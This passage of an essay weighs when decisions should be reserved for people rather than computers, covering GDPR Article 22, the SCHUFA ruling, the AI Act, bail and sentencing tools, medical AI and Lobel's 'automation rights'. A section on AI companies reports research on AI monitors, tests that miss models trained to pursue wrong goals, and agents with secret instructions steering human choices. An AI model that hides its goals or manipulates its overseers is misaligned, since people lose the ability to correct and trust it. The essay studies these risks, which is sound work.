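
Even the last of these can be sensible, because every copy of a program shares the same flaws, so one error can be a stronger reason to distrust a program than a person. This doesn't excuse Dietvorst's participants, who had just watched 10 or 15 predictions and could see that the model's errors were usually smaller. But it could excuse people who have read about one strange failure and don't know how many more to expect.

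### What follows if people still refuse?

Refusing a computer's diagnosis can reduce the number of patients diagnosed correctly, even if the refusal rests on a mistake. Suppose a campus clinic has 100 students who need a diagnosis, and they respond as Longoni's students did. If a doctor offers it, 40 come, and if the doctor is right 80% of the time, 32 get a correct diagnosis. If a computer offers it, 26 come, so even a computer that was never wrong could diagnose only 26 correctly. Someone who holds the comparative view should keep the doctor, at least until more students are willing to use the computer. The clinic could also have the computer support the doctor, which Longoni's participants didn't resist.

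A patient may also refuse treatment for a bad reason or no reason. The clinic can explain that the computer is more accurate, but it can't treat her against her will, even if she has misunderstood the statistics. Her refusal doesn't, however, oblige the clinic to provide a doctor no matter the cost.

Refusal by the public is different, because any harm falls mostly on people other than those refusing. Suppose a bail program would jail fewer people without increasing crime, as the New York simulation suggested one could. If voters reject it because they wrongly believe judges predict better, some defendants will stay in jail as a result. Those defendants might have preferred the program, but in most places they are a small minority of the electorate.

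Many people think a government has no authority without the consent of the people it governs, so they could object to overruling the public even though this argument for it seems good. On that view, public acceptance is a requirement rather than one benefit to weigh against others. A legislature that imposed computer judges on an unwilling country would be exercising a power that nobody had given it, even if the judges were excellent. Similarly, if voters elect the worse of two candidates, the better one has no right to take office.

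Consent of this kind has to apply to the institution, usually through elections and laws, rather than to each decision, since hardly any defendant agrees to go to jail. Public refusal can therefore be a reason not to give a program the power to decide, even if the program decides well. The public can still be wrong to refuse. Voters who keep defendants in jail out of a general dislike of computers use their authority badly.

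Bambauer and Risch argue, more moderately, that policymakers must consider people's preferences, for both legitimacy and practical success, whether or not they finally follow them. Huq, by contrast, suspects that the wish for a human decision may be temporary. The experiments support him on small everyday matters, where a lower price changed many people's minds, but much less on moral decisions.

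If people refuse because of a factual mistake, the government can publish the computer's record, run a trial and ask them again. Making the computer less noticeable would be easier. Logg and colleagues describe how Stitch Fix, a clothing company that combines algorithms with human stylists, puts a personal note from a stylist in every box. Customers may like this, and it does them little harm. A court that kept a judge for show while a computer decided the cases might also get fewer complaints, but the public would not have consented to the computer deciding them.

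Consent is also hard to measure after the fact, because people tend to stay with whatever they already have. Bambauer and Risch's respondents tended to stay with what they had been randomly assigned only a few minutes earlier. If a county gives bail decisions to a program and 70% of residents approve five years later, many of them may just have got used to it. Residents who now want to keep their judges may also just be used to them. A county could learn more by using the program in some courtrooms and judges in others, then asking defendants and victims in each group whether they would choose the same again.

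## Which decisions do laws and institutions reserve for people?

Legislatures have seldom waited for trials like that before reserving decisions for people. In January 1978, a year before Moor's paper appeared, France passed a data protection law that barred courts from basing any judgement of a person's conduct on a computer-generated personality profile. The law made no exception for accurate profiles, and a version of the rule is still in force.

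A rule like this fits the categorical view, because no track record could satisfy it. The legislators may still have had comparative reasons, since they could have written the same ban simply because they thought computers were bad at judging people. A rule fits the comparative view if it lets a computer decide once somebody has shown that the computer does well enough. Many rules combine the two views, and some depend mainly on who has agreed to let the computer decide.

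### Europe's ban on purely automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, is much broader than the French rule. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Refusing someone a loan or a job has such an effect, but recommending a film normally doesn't.

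As an exception, an organisation may let a computer decide if this is necessary for a contract with the person affected, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or on consent, the person can ask for a human to step in, give their own side and contest the result.

None of these exceptions depends on how well the computer decides. Even a bank with an excellent program needs a contract, a law or the customer's consent. Other parts of the GDPR require fairness and accurate data, but Article 22 is mostly about who has the power to decide. It is a weak form of the categorical view because it reserves the decision for people by default but lets a legislature or the person affected give it to a computer.

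Article 22 would not cover the bail program, because a separate EU directive covers police and criminal courts. That directive has a similar ban, but a national law can lift it if that law gives defendants at least the right to human intervention.

### When does a score become a decision?

The word "solely" in Article 22 seemed to offer an easy way round the ban, a loophole that Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* calls a long-standing concern. A bank could have a clerk click "approve" or "reject" under each score and claim that a person had decided. European regulators had advised that this wasn't enough unless the clerk had the authority and competence to change the result. It was less clear how the ban applied if one company calculated the score and another made the decision.

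According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) had its first chance to interpret Article 22 in December 2023. The case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), concerned SCHUFA, a private German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had turned down an applicant with a poor score. SCHUFA outlined how it had calculated the score but withheld the details as a trade secret. It maintained that the lender had made the decision, but the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

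The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it (quoted by Michalsons). Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the scoring agency therefore has to comply with Article 22 too. The case then went back to a court in Wiesbaden, which had to decide whether German law provided an exception.

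So a computer that officially only advises can count as deciding, depending on what people do with its advice. This makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by having a person approve the computer's output as a formality. Oddly, it also makes the ban more likely to apply to agencies with better records, because lenders will rely most heavily on the scores that predict best. The ban would not apply to an agency whose scores were so bad that every lender ignored them.

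Outsiders also can't easily tell how strongly a lender draws on a score. Suppose a lender rejects 98 of the 100 applicants with the lowest scores. Its staff may have accepted the scores without checking them, or they may have read every file carefully and found the scores nearly always right.

### Loosening the ban

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. *Beyond Simplification* (2026), a paper from the digital rights network EDRi, says the change would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions.

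The Commission also wanted to relax the contract exception. A bank can nearly always hire a clerk to assess loan applications, so it has trouble arguing that an automated decision is "necessary" for the contract. Under the proposal, the bank could automate the decision even if a clerk could have made it. EDRi fears that automated decisions would become the default in hiring, credit and access to services, with human intervention reduced to a formality.

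The Council, which represents the member states' governments, was more cautious. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reported that the Council's first compromise text dropped the attempt to weaken Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)*, an explanatory note from April 2026, described a second version that kept the prohibition but relaxed the contract test in a recital, a passage that guides how courts read the law. A later draft (Council of the EU, 2026) added that a company with several equally effective automated methods should use the least intrusive one.

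Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the country's version of Article 22 with a looser rule. Since February 2026, organisations there have generally been free to make significant decisions by computer, but they must tell the people affected, let them respond and contest the decision, and provide human intervention if they ask. A stricter rule still applies to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

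| Version | Starting point | Can a bank automate a loan decision that a clerk could make? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22 today | Banned, with exceptions | With explicit consent or under a law; doubtful on the contract exception alone |
| Commission proposal, November 2025 | Allowed on conditions | Yes |
| Council drafts, spring 2026 | Banned, with exceptions | Yes |
| British law since February 2026 | Allowed with safeguards | Yes, with tighter limits on sensitive data |

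For loans, the Council's drafts would keep the ban in name but give banks most of what the Commission offered. Keeping the ban would matter more where no exception clearly applied, because an organisation would then have to leave the decision to a person. But none of the four versions requires a bank to show that its program assesses borrowers better than a clerk does, so relaxing the ban doesn't make permission depend on that comparison.

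The EU hasn't settled on a final text. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), and negotiations will begin once the European Parliament has its own position. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects that in February.

The EU's newer Platform Work Directive is much stricter about suspending or closing the account of someone who works through an app, such as a delivery rider. Under the directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, only a human may make these decisions, even if a program has a better record than the company's managers. Ponce Del Castillo (2026) warns in *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe’s Digital Safeguards* that weakening the GDPR could still hurt these workers, because they may need its rights of access to find out how the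 company reached a decision.

### The AI Act's bans and its oversight duty

The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans some uses of AI outright, and the original bans have applied since February 2025. One covers predicting, solely from a profile or personality traits, that a person will commit a crime. Another covers social scoring, in which an organisation rates people on their behaviour or character and then treats them badly in unrelated settings or more harshly than their behaviour warrants. Both bans follow the categorical view, since proving that the predictions were accurate would not make either practice legal.

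The ban on predicting crime still allows a program to support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to criminal activity. The bail program uses the current charge and the defendant's record, so it would probably fall outside the ban and count as "high-risk" instead.

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, among other duties. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of their own tendency to trust it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The Act also requires an appropriate level of accuracy, so these rules combine human control with a performance standard. But it doesn't set the share of the system's mistakes that overseers have to catch, and Green's survey of similar policies gives little reason to assume that they will catch most of them.

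The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, in the same package as its changes to Article 22. The EU adopted the law amending the AI Act on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. So a European court that bought the bail program today would probably not have to meet the oversight duty yet.

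Lobel (2024) objects in *Automation Rights* that the Act contains no principles for comparing a system's risks with the risks of leaving the work to people. The objection seems fair, because the Act does not require a hospital to justify its choice to keep using tired staff for a task that a program does better.

### Who may decide a case in court?

Eric Loomis, the Wisconsin defendant who objected to his COMPAS score, had been charged over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser offences, including fleeing from a traffic officer, and received six years in prison. The state's Supreme Court let judges keep using such scores but set limits.

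A judge may consider the score along with other evidence, for instance when deciding whether someone could safely serve a sentence in the community. The score can't determine whether an offender goes to prison or for how long, and the judge has to give other reasons that support the sentence. Reports containing a score must also include written warnings to the judge that, among other things, the company keeps its method secret, the score describes groups and not individuals, and nobody had yet checked its accuracy on Wisconsin's population.

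The rule strictly reserves the sentencing decision for the judge, but it sets few requirements for the scores a judge may consider, which can include one that nobody has tested locally. It remains the law in Wisconsin, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in 2017.

The European judges in Luxembourg considered how heavily the lender relied on the score in practice. Under the Wisconsin judges' rule, however, a judge largely complies by giving independent reasons, even if the judge thought of them only after seeing the score.

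Under a more general law that Virginia passed in 2025, an AI tool may make recommendations about bail, sentencing or parole, but a person has to make the decision, and the defendant can challenge the recommendation. The bail program therefore could not release or jail anyone there, however good its record. China's Supreme People's Court was more explicit in December 2022, when it said that AI must not replace judges however far the technology advances. The preamble to the EU's AI Act also treats the final decision in court as one for humans.

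Reports that computers are already replacing judges are often wrong. In 2019 the press reported that Estonia was building a "robot judge" for small claims, but the country's justice ministry later denied that the project existed.

Arbitration leaves more room for experiment, because both sides have usually agreed to settle their dispute outside court. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued entirely in writing. The association trained it on more than 1,500 earlier construction cases. If the parties opt in, the system analyses the claims and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator checks, changes if necessary and signs.

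This arrangement is also a mixture. The association used human arbitrators' work to develop and check the program, but agreement between the program and the arbitrators doesn't show that either was right, which is also the weakness of MYCIN's approval rate. A person signs the decision whatever the program's record. If the arbitrator comes to accept nearly every draft, a losing builder may reasonably question whether the arbitrator or the program decided the case.

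### Denying treatment and diagnosing disease

American health insurers often decide in advance whether they will pay for a treatment. Since January 2025, California has let them use AI in this work, but the AI may not deny, delay or change care on the ground that the care isn't medically necessary. Only a doctor or another qualified health professional may do that. Arizona passed a similar law in 2025, which took effect in July 2026.

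These laws restrict only denials, so software may still approve a request. Suppose a program would deny 1,000 requests, 100 of them wrongly. The doctors who review them overturn 40 of the wrong denials but also approve 60 requests that the insurer should have refused. The number of errors rises from 100 to 120, yet 40 more patients get treatment they need. A legislature that cares much more about untreated patients than about insurers' costs could reasonably prefer this result, so the rule can be defended by comparing outcomes with and without review, even though it contains no test of performance.

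The insurer's financial interest is another reason for the rule. A program that denies too many requests saves the company money, so the company has little incentive to look for the fault. But the reviewing doctors may work for the same insurer. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months with the help of a computer system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed this account of its process. If the report was accurate, requiring a doctor to decide would have done very little to protect those patients.

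Since August 2025, an Illinois law that Weizenbaum might have welcomed has barred AI from conducting therapy with patients or making therapeutic decisions independently. A licensed professional must review any treatment plan that AI produces, but therapists may use AI for administrative work such as scheduling. The law doesn't allow a company to win permission by running the sort of trial McCarthy proposed.

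In diagnosis, by contrast, a regulator has allowed a computer to make some decisions. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a program that examines photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes and decides whether to refer the patient to a specialist. No doctor has to interpret the images, so a general practice can use it without an eye specialist.

The company first had to test the program on patients, against targets set in advance. The trial recruited 900 people with diabetes at ten American primary care sites, and the researchers could fully analyse the results of 819. For comparison, experts at a separate reading centre graded more detailed images of the same eyes. The program identified 87.2% of the patients with more than mild disease, against a target of 85%, and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others, against a target of 82.5%.

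This is close to the comparative view, although the trial compared the program with an expert standard rather than with the doctors it might replace. The permission also covers only one disease, in adults who haven't already been diagnosed with it. The standard for that decision is fairly clear, and a specialist still treats any disease the program finds.

Utah began a pilot in January 2026 that lets a program from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs without a doctor approving each one. The program can't start new treatments or renew controlled drugs such as opioids. Doctors have to check the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the program can renew drugs in that class on its own.

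The company also reported that the program's treatment plans had matched doctors' in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. Renewing a prescription is a different task, so the 250 checks are more relevant. But 250 renewals without a mistake would only rule out error rates above about 1.2%, which would still allow up to about 1,200 mistakes in a class with 100,000 renewals. The pilot's safety therefore depends heavily on how serious any mistakes are and how soon someone notices them.

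### What AI companies keep for people

The companies that build the most capable AI systems are also deciding what to delegate to them, with hardly any law to guide them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the testing organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes three things a company can hand over: doing the research, reviewing it, and making decisions about it.

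Companies have handed over much of the first two. Claude writes most of Anthropic's new code. By August 2026, it also "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from start to finish while people supervised and approved the output. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of AI activity each week, and people read about 50 of them.

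Decision-making has shifted least to computers. People still set the broad direction of research, and senior staff, including chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees, still make what Pistillo and colleagues call go/no-go decisions, such as whether to release a model. The detailed section of their report says that people still control the consequential decisions, although its summary suggests that companies are increasingly handing over decisions about safety and deployment.

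It is much less clear which of these decisions will stay there. Pistillo and colleagues suggest several that a company might reserve for people:

- approving an expensive training run
- deploying a model inside or outside the company
- weakening the oversight of AI agents
- shutting down an agent or a training run

No company has made clear which decisions it would reserve for people however capable its agents became. Anthropic is considering human approval for "certain decisions" but hasn't said which. Companies also choose what to publish, when to publish it and which measures to use. Companies therefore haven't committed to keep leaving decisions to people, and competition gives each one a reason to stop, because waiting for people slows the work down.

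Someone who holds the comparative view has a good reason to keep these decisions with people for now. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones that researchers had deliberately trained to pursue the wrong goals. If tests can't do that, a good test record is weak evidence that a company can trust its agents to approve their own successors.

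Requiring a person to sign off may not be enough. In one trial that the report cites, AI agents had secret instructions to favour one option, and people chose it 86% of the time. Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies mix deliberately flawed proposals with real ones and publish how many of the flawed ones their managers reject. American airport security already does something similar by showing fake images of weapons on the screens of staff who check luggage.

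The same test could help with the problem that SCHUFA left unresolved. A regulator could insert some plainly wrong scores into a lender's files. If the staff caught most of them, they would probably be reviewing the other scores too, rather than simply accepting them. The lender would have to correct the planted scores before they affected a real applicant, and the staff might be more careful than usual if they knew about the test.

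### Should the law ever require a computer?

Nearly all of these rules limit what computers may decide. Lobel, a law professor at the University of San Diego, thinks the law should sometimes favor automated decisions instead. If a computer does a job better than people, Lobel argues, high stakes are a reason to use it, because worse decisions would harm more people. Lobel therefore wants "automation rights", under which people could demand an automated decision and institutions would sometimes have a duty to provide one. The law would also sometimes forbid people to intervene.

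Lobel would compare computers and people on current performance, how many people each can serve, how well anyone can explain their decisions and trace their failures, how fast each improves, and who is liable for mistakes. This proposal applies the comparative view to law and goes further than Moor, who thought a computer's competence could justify letting it decide but proposed no legal duty to use one.

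Lobel's best example comes from aviation. Aircraft at cruising height may fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is holding the altitude. The rule requires automation because pilots can't hold a height as precisely by hand. But it doesn't fully exclude humans, since pilots can still disconnect the autopilot when they need to, for instance in severe turbulence.

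Lobel's other examples are weaker. One is an official figure attributing 94% of serious road crashes to human error. That figure counts crashes in which investigators assigned the last critical failure to the driver, and a computer might have failed in some of the same situations. Lobel also says the evidence shows that tools such as COMPAS reduce racial bias overall, which is too confident given how much results vary between tools and courts. A duty to automate would need at least as much evidence as a permission to automate, because it would remove the option of going back to people if the program did badly.

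The argument is stronger where a computer only has to apply a settled rule. Some American states let people clear old criminal records, but many who qualify never apply. Lobel endorses a proposal to have the state find and clear these records automatically. No one has to judge a person's character, and each month of delay can leave someone without a job. A law that required automation would spare people the application without taking away a hearing they wanted.

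The main reply to Lobel is that people should keep some decisions, even if they make a few more errors, so that someone must answer for each one. It's unfair to blame a doctor for a program's mistakes if the law forbids the doctor to overrule it. A judge who has to sign a criminal sentence can be questioned on appeal, criticised by name and sometimes removed. Engin and colleagues think a program can't bear that kind of responsibility.

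How acceptable it is to reserve a decision for people depends on how much harm doing so causes, which a legislature can sometimes estimate. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients with diabetes, and 240 of them have eye damage. If IDx-DR examines everyone during an ordinary appointment and performs as it did in its trial, it will find about 209 of them. If the law required an eye specialist to make the decision and only half the patients went to see one, even a perfect specialist would find only about 120. The requirement would leave about 89 more people with undetected damage, some of whom could lose their sight.

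Accountability also doesn't always require a person to make the decision. The company behind IDx-DR has taken out malpractice insurance, so a patient whom the program wrongly clears has someone to sue. Money can at least partly compensate the patient for a missed diagnosis. It is much less use to a defendant who wants a public official to justify a prison sentence, or to a public that wants to know who approved the release of a dangerous AI model.
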